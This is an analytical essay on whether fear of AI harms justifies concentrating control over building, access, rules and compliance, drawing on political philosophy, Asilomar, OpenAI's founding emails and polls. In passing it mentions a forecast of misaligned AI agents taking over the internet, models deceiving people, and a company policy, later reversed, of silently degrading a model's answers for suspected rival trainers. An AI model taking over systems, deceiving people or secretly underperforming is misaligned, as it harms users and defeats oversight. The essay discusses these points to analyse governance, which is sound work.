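# Does concern about AI harms justify concentrating control over the response?

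## What is being claimed, and the terms of the dispute

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow the rate at which it makes AI models more capable. Critics asked who should set that rate. Dave Karpf answered in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that it should not be Amodei.

The dispute is about whether the dangers of AI justify letting a small number of people decide what to do about them. People who worry about these dangers believe AI may do serious harm because people misuse it to attack computer networks or make biological weapons, because its makers lose control of it, or because it throws economies into disorder. Many people who believe this still reject giving a small group control over the response.

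### Control, and what it means to concentrate it

Concern here means the belief that such harm is likely enough and bad enough to call for action. It is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The response means the decisions people make to prevent the harm: who builds the technology, who gets access to it, what the rules are, and who judges whether builders and users have followed them.

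Control over the response is harder to define. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and stop or limit the action while doing so can still change the outcome. A right to warn, audit or recommend does not meet this definition. The paper also distinguishes technical control (whether anyone can monitor or shut down a system) from institutional control (whether somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so). The dispute over concentration is about institutional control, which achieves little without technical control. For example, a minister may order a company to switch off a model, but the order achieves nothing if copies are already running elsewhere.

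The definition also requires accountability for failing to act, which makes it too strict for the present question. An executive who can halt a model and answers to nobody would lack control by this test, yet critics of concentration worry about exactly that kind of person. It is better to use "control" to mean the power itself and to ask about accountability separately.

Control becomes more concentrated when fewer independent parties can make, block or reverse decisions about AI. Five auditors whom one company hires and can dismiss add little to the number of independent parties, because they depend on that company. The parties that can make a decision also need to be counted separately from those that can block it. For example, if a country lets only one project train the largest models, but a regulator, a court and a legislature can each halt it, then one party can decide to train and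 three can block that decision.

The decisions fall under four powers: building the technology, granting access to it, writing the rules, and judging compliance. Other sources divide them similarly. Rosenbacke and colleagues separate the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and observe that different parties hold these with no structure connecting them. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) distinguishes who may release a dangerous capability, who may authorise a particular use of it inside a business, and what proof must survive afterwards. Stopping belongs to each of the four powers rather than forming a fifth, since somebody can stop a training run, a release, a rule or a verdict.

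A single company, a group of companies, a state, an international body or a community of experts could hold any of these powers. A single company builds its own models and usually picks its own customers. As a group, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, the companies will fund the authority, and it will coordinate testing before release and the reporting of incidents. A state could go as far as bringing all work on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, into one project under its direct control, as the US government does in the scenario in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects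 nuclear sites, as a model for an international body. The researchers and outside evaluators who specialise in AI safety are an example of a community of experts.

Control over one part of AI may be concentrated while control over another is spread more widely. In June 2026 several American companies were building frontier models, but the federal government had begun to decide who could use them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recounts that the government revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's latest model, because of security fears. OpenAI then released its GPT-5.6 models at first only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted, though it objected to such a process as a long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Control over the rules also became more concentrated. In early August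 the administration reportedly finished a framework for frontier models and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme "voluntary" in name only. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that in mid-October outsiders still did not know which models it covered.

Responsibility for judging compliance moved in the other direction. On 29 September the heads of the largest AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leaves audits to the companies' own boards. Görgen (2026) notes in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the accord provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. Each company is therefore its own only judge, and counting the many judges across the industry would miss the concentration that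 matters.

Access to AI models can also spread while building them stays concentrated. Only a few firms may be able to train a given model, but a firm that publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, loses control over them, as Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* includes a proposal for a joint project of the United States, its allies and private firms, which it estimates would cut the number of frontier projects "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". That estimate covers only how many projects would build frontier models, not who would use the models, write the project's rules or inspect it.

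### The bare argument

In its simplest form the step from concern to concentrated control runs as follows:

1. AI could cause grave harm.
2. People can prevent that harm.
3. Some people see the harm more clearly than others do.
4. Therefore, those people should control its prevention.

Opponents tend to state the claim more bluntly than the people accused of holding it. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told reporters that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it". Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic can build safe and powerful AI (Nolan 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). Amodei called the charge "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" (Lichtenberg 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). He has asked for outside evaluators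 and for government rules that would bind his own company, so the four lines are not a fair statement of his position, but they do show what anyone must add to get from concern about AI harms to concentrated control.

The argument is invalid because all three premises can be true and the conclusion false. Suppose a volcanologist sees more clearly than anyone that a mountain is about to erupt, and that an evacuation would save everyone in the town below. It does not follow that she should command the evacuation. She could instead advise the mayor, who has the buses, the police and the authority to order people out of their homes. Premises 1 to 3 do not address who should decide, so they cannot settle that question alone.

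The argument has two further gaps. First, premise 3 may apply to several groups that disagree with one another, and they cannot all be in charge. Some of the people most worried about AI want to halt its development, while Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls a halt both infeasible and undesirable. Second, the conclusion does not specify which of the four powers the clear-sighted should have, which makes it easy to argue for one and assume the others without argument.

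A bridging premise is an extra claim that would let someone conclude "these people should hold control" from "this danger is grave". Arguments for concentrating control rely mainly on four such premises.

The argument from superior knowledge makes two claims, that those who see the danger most clearly also know best what to do about it, and that knowing best entitles them to decide. Evidence for the first is not evidence for the second. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026), the computer scientists Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez grant that the frontier companies have the most visibility into what their models can do, but argue that regulation will fail as long as the expertise stays inside those companies.

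Greater care is the claim that people who fear the harm will handle the technology more carefully than whoever would otherwise control it. It starts from a premise Amodei argues for, that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI "and the societies that govern it". If he is right, it matters a great deal who builds AI, but the choices of those who govern it matter too. For the claim to hold, the people who are worried must be more careful than their actual rivals and stay so under commercial pressure. According to Lichtenberg, Amodei told an interviewer in 2025 that safety efforts succeed only under trustworthy leaders with sincere motives, which would make success depend a good deal on qualities the public cannot inspect.

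Safety in small numbers is the claim that the fewer people hold a dangerous power, the less likely it is that one of them will misuse it or blunder. If each of *n* independent holders has probability *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1 per cent, that chance is about 4 per cent for four holders and 63 per cent for a hundred. This reasoning applies to powers that any one holder can abuse alone. With the power to block, more holders reduce the risk. If an inspector would miss a dangerous release one time in five, a lone inspector lets through 20 per cent of them, while three independent inspectors, any of whom can stop a release, let through less than 1 per cent. So the premise, where it holds, favours few builders or users and many checkers. It also assumes that *p* stays the same as the number of holders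 falls, but a sole holder with no rival or critic may well grow less careful.

The argument from lack of time is that the harm will arrive before ordinary procedures, such as legislation or a treaty, can deal with it, so whoever can act now should. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Most parliaments usually act more slowly than that. But this argument justifies control only while time is short. It also favours whoever already has the means to act, who may not be the person who saw the danger.

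These premises support giving power to different holders. Superior knowledge is a reason to put experts in charge of rules and compliance, greater care is a reason to let a company worried about AI harms build AI, and lack of time is usually a reason to give power to the executive branch of a government. Anyone who relies on several of these premises has to show that they justify giving the same power to the same holder.

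### Two kinds of critique

According to the causal critique, AI companies' risk narratives produce rules that favour those companies. A risk narrative is an account of what the danger is, who causes it and who can stop it, and any such account favours some policies over others. The result would be a form of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. Lichtenberg quotes a 2025 statement in which Nvidia accused Amodei of regulatory capture and said he was lobbying against open-source AI. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026), the journalist Brian Merchant attacked a bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. He considered and rejected a generous reading, in which people who genuinely fear their own technology want the government to be able to step in.

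This charge is empirical, so we can check whether the warnings changed the rules and whether the new rules helped the people who had given the warnings. The critics' interests prove as little as the companies' do. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains customers when more companies build AI. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, has invested in Anthropic and could expect to profit if it became part of an oligopoly. Yet Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reported that he warned in September 2026 that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI were pushing risked creating one.

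Other critics make the normative argument that concentrated control would be illegitimate or dangerous even if the warnings are true. Legitimacy is the standing to make decisions that others have reason to accept as binding, and a person can lack it while being right. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. But he criticizes Anthropic for adopting a policy that could silently worsen its model's answers for users who seemed to be training rival systems, which the company reversed after researchers protested. He objects mainly to the company's assumption that the decision was its own to make, more than to the quality of the decision.

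That is an objection from legitimacy. The objection from danger is separate and has a gap much like the one in the bare argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe. It adds that concentration alone does not show that catastrophe would follow, because one must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the means of correcting it fail. Critics who argue from the danger of concentration therefore also need a premise linking concentration to catastrophe.

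The two critiques depend on different evidence. If a safety law turned out to be very expensive for its corporate sponsors, that would weaken the causal critique but not Konwinski's.

### Truth, sincerity, benefit and authority

Most arguments about AI warnings conflate four questions: whether the danger is real, whether the person warning of it is sincere, who gains from the warning, and who should decide how to respond. Karpf treats the last three separately. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that letting the industry shape its own regulation would be a mistake even if its leaders mean well.

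A warning can be both true and self-serving. A firm that makes flood barriers gains when it warns a town about the river, but that doesn't affect whether the river will rise. The firm's gain is a good reason to look for evidence from someone who does not share it. Such evidence is scarce for frontier AI because the companies pressing for safety rules also have the best access to the models. Asawa and Gonzalez allow that the companies may be acting in good faith but still think it naive to take their policy advice at face value.

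A sincere warning can be mistaken about the danger, its timing or its remedy. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in the largest AI experiments. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive anyone in a significant way, and researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. Either he or the people who signed the letter out of real fear were sincerely mistaken about the timing. Sincerity is also hard to establish. Richard Ngo notes in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that well-meant efforts to reduce AI risk often gather power, a tendency he calls structural power-seeking, and so lead to the same outcomes as selfish ones.

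Favourable answers to the other three questions do not establish authority. Someone might give a warning that is true, sincere and against their own interests, and still have no more authority than the volcanologist to order a town's evacuation. An elected government may have that authority and still misjudge the risk of an eruption.

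## Whether seeing a danger gives a right to decide about it

Philosophers call rule by those who know best epistocracy. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, sets out an influential argument for it. In plain words it runs:

1. Political questions have right answers.
2. Only a small group knows those answers.
3. If political questions have right answers and some people know them, those people should rule.
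4. Therefore, that small group should rule.

The argument from superior knowledge applies this reasoning to AI. It is valid, unlike the bare argument for concentrated control, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject at least one of its premises.

A given AI model either can or cannot help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, and people who test models for a living know more about that than most voters do. This is a problem for the many democrats who deny that politics has right answers, or who hold that ordinary people know them as well as anyone does. These claims are hard to defend outside technical matters too. Viehoff (2016) points out in *Authority and Expertise* that it is hard to make sense of criticising politicians or choosing between candidates unless some decisions are better than others and some people are better at making them.

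The remaining claim is that those who know should rule, which means having authority over others. Viehoff defines authority as the power to impose duties on other people at will. If an AI expert tells a developer not to help terrorists make nerve gas, she creates no new duty, because the developer already had that one. She would have authority if, by ordering a three-month delay, she could give the developer a duty to wait, even if the delay was a mistake.

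### The expert/boss fallacy

The political philosopher David Estlund thinks that knowing more than others does not give anyone the right to decide for them. He was responding, in the online magazine Cato Unbound, to the economist Bryan Caplan, who had argued that voters hold systematically mistaken beliefs about economics and that societies should rely less on democracy. Estlund called the step from "I'm right about what the law should be" to "I should rule" the expert/boss fallacy.

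Getting from seeing a danger to having a right to decide about it takes a further principle. Estlund considers the obvious one, that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce the laws. Under that principle, we could settle whether Catholics have a right to rule everyone else just by deciding whether Catholicism is true, and if Catholics were powerful enough, only they would need to decide. The principle is no better when applied to economists, and it is hard to see why it would be better when applied to AI safety researchers.

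Estlund proposes that expertise can justify authority only if a wide range of people could accept the claim to expertise. The range excludes people whose views are crazy or vicious but includes many whose views are simply wrong. He conjectures that no division of citizens into those who know about politics and those who don't would pass this test.

One reason is that experts may share some trait that distorts their judgement. Caplan controlled for race, class, gender and religion in his research, but Estlund replied that other such traits may yet be found, and that a citizen can reasonably suspect this without being able to prove it. It is easy to suspect people at frontier AI companies of such a bias, because they chose to build the technology and many own shares in their employer. Even if they knew everything about their models, they could still overvalue what the models are meant to achieve.

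Caplan objected that majorities boss people too. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses*, Estlund agreed and said he believes there are legitimate bosses. He denies only that "because I know best" is enough to make someone a legitimate boss.

The weak point in his test is deciding who counts as reasonable. Some people think human extinction from AI is science fiction, and others think it more likely than not. If both views count as reasonable, hardly any claim to expertise about AI risk could pass the test, including one from a government's own scientists. But whoever excludes either view has already settled most of the dispute. Viehoff notes that critics doubt whether there is any principled way to decide who counts.

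Lippert-Rasmussen objects that Estlund's argument does not block every form of rule by experts. In *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, Jeffrey mentions two forms milder than rule by Plato's philosopher-kings. Jason Brennan has proposed that everyone should vote but that a body of experts could strike down laws, but not make them. Thomas Christiano has described a system in which citizens choose the aims and experts choose the means. An AI safety council that could halt releases but not order them would resemble Brennan's body. People who doubted its judgement would have less to fear from it than from a council with full powers, though halting a release can also do harm, for example by keeping a useful medical system from patients.

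Lippert-Rasmussen also thinks that expertise does not always warrant authority, but his reason is that the available options can depend on who is deciding. Suppose an expert board could choose between policies worth 5 and 7, while a parliament, with which people cooperate more readily, could choose among policies worth 6, 8 and 10. Even if parliament misjudges and picks the policy worth 8, everyone is better off than under the board's best policy. This could easily happen with AI, since a parliament can fund inspectors or ratify a treaty and a company's safety team can do neither. But it depends on the facts of each case, and where experts have the better options, the argument supports giving them authority.

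### What obeying an expert has to gain us

Viehoff's argument starts from what obedience could do for the person who obeys, and it doesn't require a test of reasonableness. On a plane, a passenger with no training follows a doctor's instructions for reviving someone because he is more likely to save a life that way than by using his own judgement. The doctor's authority can make up for the passenger's unreliability only if the passenger is better at identifying the doctor than at working out what to do himself.

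Whether a citizen gains by obeying an expert depends on how well he can tell experts from impostors. Suppose that a citizen acting alone makes the right choice 60 per cent of the time, a true expert 90 per cent and an impostor 30 per cent. If he picks the true expert with probability *q*, obeying gives him the right choice with probability 0.9*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*). This is more than 0.6 only when *q* is more than a half, so he gains nothing by obeying if he can only guess at random between the two.

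Because law binds everybody, most citizens have to settle on the same expert, which is harder than each finding a reliable one. They could often agree on a shoemaker or a doctor. Someone who cannot make a shoe can tell whether it fits, and two people who disagree about medicine can both see that one doctor's patients recover more often. But a citizen can judge someone's past moral decisions only by his own considered moral view, so citizens whose views differ will pick different experts. Governments can't avoid moral questions, since they have to weigh one good against another.

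Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, contrasted his company's approach to guardrails with Anthropic's by saying that the world should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers (quoted in Austin). Both companies employ people who know frontier models as well as anyone, so more technical knowledge is unlikely to settle which company strikes the better balance. Citizens will tend to think OpenAI's approach wiser if they care most about personal freedom, and Anthropic's if they care most about avoiding disaster.

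Viehoff considers a way round this, in which people obey whoever bears a recognised mark, such as a title, without asking what it stands for. He thinks it would go wrong in politics. Power brings rewards, so people without expertise would try to acquire the mark, and those already in power would have little reason to correct the practice. A reputation for taking AI safety seriously could become such a mark. A company can earn that reputation by hiring well-known researchers and publishing warnings, whether or not it gets better at preventing harm.

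Viehoff does leave room for experts. If citizens have democratically taken on a duty to limit the spread of an infection, and the best way to do so is to obey the government's chief scientist, the chief scientist may have authority over how they do it. Voters and lawmakers may also favour experts when they fill an office, provided the office's authority comes from something other than expertise. So a parliament could create an AI regulator and staff it with AI researchers, and companies would have to obey it because parliament had set it up. Viehoff warns that rules for filling offices tend to outlast the problems they were meant to solve, which is a good reason not to fix the qualifications for such a regulator for decades.

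### Doctors, air-safety regulators and AI

Viehoff's argument against rule by experts is compatible with requiring airlines to obey air-safety regulators. Nearly everyone wants to prevent plane crashes, so the regulator mostly decides how to reach a goal that others have set. Crashes are public, and in the United States a separate agency investigates them, so outsiders can see whether the rules work. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, regulators abroad grounded the model before the American regulator did, and Congress later tightened the certification process. Elected politicians can also replace the regulator's head or change its powers. A doctor has much less power than a regulator, since most patients can refuse treatment or go elsewhere.

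People only partly agree on the goals for AI. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* on a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans said that keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation were important priorities for the government. They differed more over environmental harm and competition with other countries. Even the agreement gives a regulator limited guidance, because someone who wants both human control and innovation has not said how much innovation they would give up for a little more control.

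Nobody has a track record of preventing the worst AI harms, because those harms have never happened. If a company restricts a model and no disaster follows, the restriction may have worked or there may have been nothing to prevent. Similarly, Amodei thinks the 2023 call for a pause came too early, but nothing that has happened since can show what a pause would have achieved. Outsiders can check narrower claims, such as a forecast that the next model will be able to break into a certain kind of network. Evaluators who repeatedly make accurate forecasts of this kind deserve trust about what models can do, but their accuracy gives little reason to trust them on who should be allowed to use the models.

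The public has the least power to dismiss decision-makers when companies make the decisions. As Austin says, nobody elected Altman. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say they modelled their planned Standards Authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin replies that self-regulation works for brokers only because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that the AI companies' authority would have no such overseer. Government control has the advantage that voters can remove the politicians who control access to models. That advantage is smaller while the government keeps its framework for frontier models secret, because voters cannot read the framework to judge it.

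Jeffrey is more willing than Viehoff or Estlund to give experts authority. She defends letting expert institutions make binding decisions in narrow fields that are not themselves political, such as public health or climate science. Professions in those fields already have standards for who counts as an expert, so nobody has to identify a moral expert. She suggests that when the US National Weather Service determines that an emergency exists, the federal disaster agency's powers should start automatically, without waiting for a president or a governor. She would also replace presidential appointment and removal of agency heads with peer assessment of their qualifications. Her main example of an existing institution like this is the World Trade Organization, which she thinks has the final say because of its expertise. That is doubtful, since its member states agreed by treaty to accept its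 rulings.

To preserve citizens' say, Jeffrey would require expert bodies to issue directives that leave people real options they can follow without giving up their reasonable fundamental commitments. Her example is Liberia in 2014, where some people refused to follow Ebola measures that clashed with their burial customs and religious beliefs. An order to evacuate or pay a fine would not meet her condition, because some of those people could not pay.

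Her proposal suits some decisions about access to AI. For example, a regulator could let a hospital choose between a powerful model with monitoring and a weaker one without it. But the proposal is a poor fit for decisions about building and publishing models, because a developer who publishes a dangerous model's weights out of a commitment to openness exposes everyone else to the consequences. AI safety is also a young field without medicine's settled professional standards, and many of its experts work for the companies they would be judging. Taking away elected officials' power of removal seems least wise in a field with so little track record.

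### Fear, expertise and public opinion

The experts discussed so far really do know better. Many people who warn about AI don't claim that much, and their fear is weak evidence that they know what to do. A passenger who smells smoke is right to shout, but she may have no idea how to put out the fire. Preventing harm from AI takes knowledge of the models, of the people who might misuse them, and of how companies behave under rules. A machine-learning researcher may understand the models but know very little about the other two. Even researchers who know the models well disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

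Fear of AI is also too common to single out a small group as the people who should decide. If worry about AI gave people a right to decide, well over 100 million Americans would have it. In the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, 64 per cent said that AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. Those who said too fast included 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. A Wall Street Journal poll that Austin cites found 57 per cent in favour of immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent in favour of a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards.

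A defender of concentrated control could answer, with some support, that the public wants experts in charge. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked American adults who should determine its development, the top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. AI companies came fourth. According to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74 per cent of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. People seem willing to leave decisions to specialists in public or independent bodies, which is close to what Viehoff allows.

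They trust the politicians who would set up such bodies much less. Labow reports that 39 per cent of adults trust neither party to handle AI well. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63 per cent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. The polls also differ on which level of government should act. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found 52 per cent in favour of federal leadership, while Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, reports that voters trust the states over the federal government by more than three to one. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, also from an advocacy group, 70 per cent wanted states to keep some authority over AI. These answers conflict less than they seem to, since someone may want Washington to lead and still want the states to be able to act, but they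 give little support to putting all the rule-making in one place.

The results of such polls also depend a good deal on wording. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is hard to reconcile with a majority for a pause. The Journal's figure, as Austin gives it, also covers data centres, which some people may oppose for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. Negative views still outnumbered positive ones in all five, so the general unease does not depend on one question.

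*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll in which Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future. How much they care is less clear, because the same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician who had clashed with the AI industry, which is a reason for some caution about its results.

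These surveys undermine the idea that a few far-sighted people must act because the public does not care about the risk. They cannot show whether AI is dangerous or whether a pause would help, and they cover only Americans, although a decision in Washington or San Francisco may affect everyone.

### Recombinant DNA and the Cambridge review

Scientists have faced this problem before. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria with new genes might escape and spread disease, perhaps cancer. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments, and they largely did.

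In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to work out how the research could resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each type of experiment and to postpone the most dangerous ones. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, issued similar guidelines for the scientists it paid.

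Officials in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, did not accept that as final. Harvard was planning a laboratory for some of the riskier permitted experiments. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings that summer, and the city council asked for a temporary halt. The city then set up a review board of residents who did not work on recombinant DNA, including a nurse, a doctor, a structural engineer and a man who ran a heating-oil business. After hearing from scientists on both sides for months, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the federal guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council wrote the recommendations into law in February.

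The scientists deserve a lot of credit. They raised the alarm before anyone had come to harm, when hardly anyone else could have known there was something to worry about, and they delayed their own work to do it. Their rules were cautious and easy to change, and the National Institutes of Health relaxed them as evidence built up that the risks were smaller than many had feared. Residents with no stake in the research examined the rules closely and kept nearly all of them, which is about as good an outside check on expert judgement as one could hope for.

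Objections to Asilomar are mostly about who made the decisions. Many of the people there wanted to use recombinant DNA in their own research. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the halt. The organisers limited the meeting to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings, which other people might have put first. The National Institutes of Health then had to police research it also funded, and its guidelines did not bind private companies.

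Estlund's distinction fits the episode well. The scientists at Asilomar were largely right about precautions, but that did not entitle them to decide what risks the people of Cambridge should live with. The review board had a better claim, because the city had appointed it and residents could vote out the councillors who acted on its advice. Its review delayed the researchers by some months, which may be too long in an emergency. Scientists who feared that lay people would panic and ban the work were wrong about Cambridge, but one city full of universities is limited evidence about other places.

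Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson raised a similar worry about AI in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They argued that the technical agenda then dominant in AI safety was too narrow, and that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions around them, could limit the dangers. The omissions at Asilomar show why a narrow agenda is a problem. In AI, for instance, engineers might prove that a model reliably does what its owner wants without anyone asking whether the owner should have that much power.

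A board like the one in Cambridge could ask, but enforcing the answer would be harder. Cambridge had authority over laboratories inside its boundaries, while an AI company can serve the city's residents from a data centre in another state.

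## The argument that the most worried developers should build AI

Several leading AI companies began with people who feared AI and decided to build it themselves. Their argument relies on the claim of greater care, but it needs five premises in all:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI, whatever the people who worry about it do.
2. The risk depends on who builds it.
3. A worried builder will be more careful than its rivals.
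4. Its care will survive the need for money and the pressure of competition.
5. Its entry will not speed up the race so much that the added danger cancels the gain.

If all five hold, the world is safer with the worried builder than without it. That would justify building AI, but not holding any of the other three powers. A company that joins the race adds one more independent builder, so it concentrates control over building only if it gets so far ahead that its rivals no longer matter.

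### Someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, the leading AI laboratory of the time, the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles these messages and other emails made public through a lawsuit between the two men and through OpenAI's own posts.

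Altman gave no reason to think that Google would be a worse builder than the people he had in mind. A month later he proposed that five people govern the project: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. A foundation would own the technology and use it for "the good of the world". The five would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. He also wanted to hold back a letter about regulation until the project was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

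In the same email, Altman wrote that the safest future seemed to be a distributed one, in which AI empowers individuals. OpenAI's founders kept returning to this idea. In his draft of the December 2015 launch announcement, Altman wrote that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote in March 2016 that many agents of roughly equal ability could keep a bad one in check. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that AI is safer when few people control it. But a handful of people would still decide how and when to spread AI.

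OpenAI's founders were soon reconsidering how much to share. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is blacked out warned Musk that publishing AI openly might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that sharing the science helped with recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever had a point, since a careless group with a lot of hardware could have used whatever OpenAI published. But the public had mostly heard that OpenAI would share its work.

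### The same fear, turned on Musk and Altman

Musk's fear of Google centred on Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if the company won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computers and that a non-profit could not raise that much. They began negotiating with Musk over a company that could take investors. According to OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), he asked for a majority of the shares and the post of chief executive. Musk wrote in September that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected his share of the votes to fall quickly to about a quarter. He imagined a board of 12 to 16 people with "strong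 & sensible morals", which might end up "deciding the fate of the world".

On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and told Musk it was therefore a bad idea to set up "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but during the negotiation they had come to believe that absolute control mattered a great deal to him. He had also told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because they thought the company would matter more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI.

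They then told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement, because they didn't understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him and because his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and wanted to know how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control.

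Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough, and he left the board in early 2018. Altman became chief executive. OpenAI published these emails to defend itself in court against Musk, so its choice of extracts and commentary favours its side, but the emails are still damaging to nearly everyone in them, including Altman.

The admission about money bears directly on the fourth premise. OpenAI was a non-profit less than two years old, and its founders had talked constantly about the stakes, yet two of them found that their own shares had affected their thinking about who should control AGI.

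### Each guardian distrusted by the next

The distrust began before OpenAI and continued after 2017. DeepMind's founders also worried about the technology they were building. Shane Legg, one of the three, had called AI his number one risk for the century, and the founders asked Google for an ethics board when they sold it the company. Altman and Musk did not trust DeepMind. In 2021 Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Musk started xAI in 2023. Sutskever joined the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman that year, then left and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

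Each new founder could make the same argument, that powerful AI is coming, the people in the lead cannot be trusted with it, and someone more careful must therefore catch up with them. Brockman and Sutskever saw that founders should not exempt themselves from this distrust. If fear of a dictator is a reason to keep AGI away from Hassabis, it is equally a reason to keep it away from Musk, however good his intentions.

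Some builders may be more careful than others. Some of the founders who left earlier companies may have been right about the people they left, in which case each new company could have been better than the last. But the third premise depends on a comparison between builders, and each founder makes it in his own favour. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, and an outsider cannot tell from the argument which one, if any, is right. Because the earlier companies stay in business, each new one also adds to the number racing to build AI, which weakens the fifth premise.

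Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of betraying the non-profit mission he had funded. At the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, Altman testified that OpenAI's founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", whatever that person's intentions. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May and dismissed his claims.

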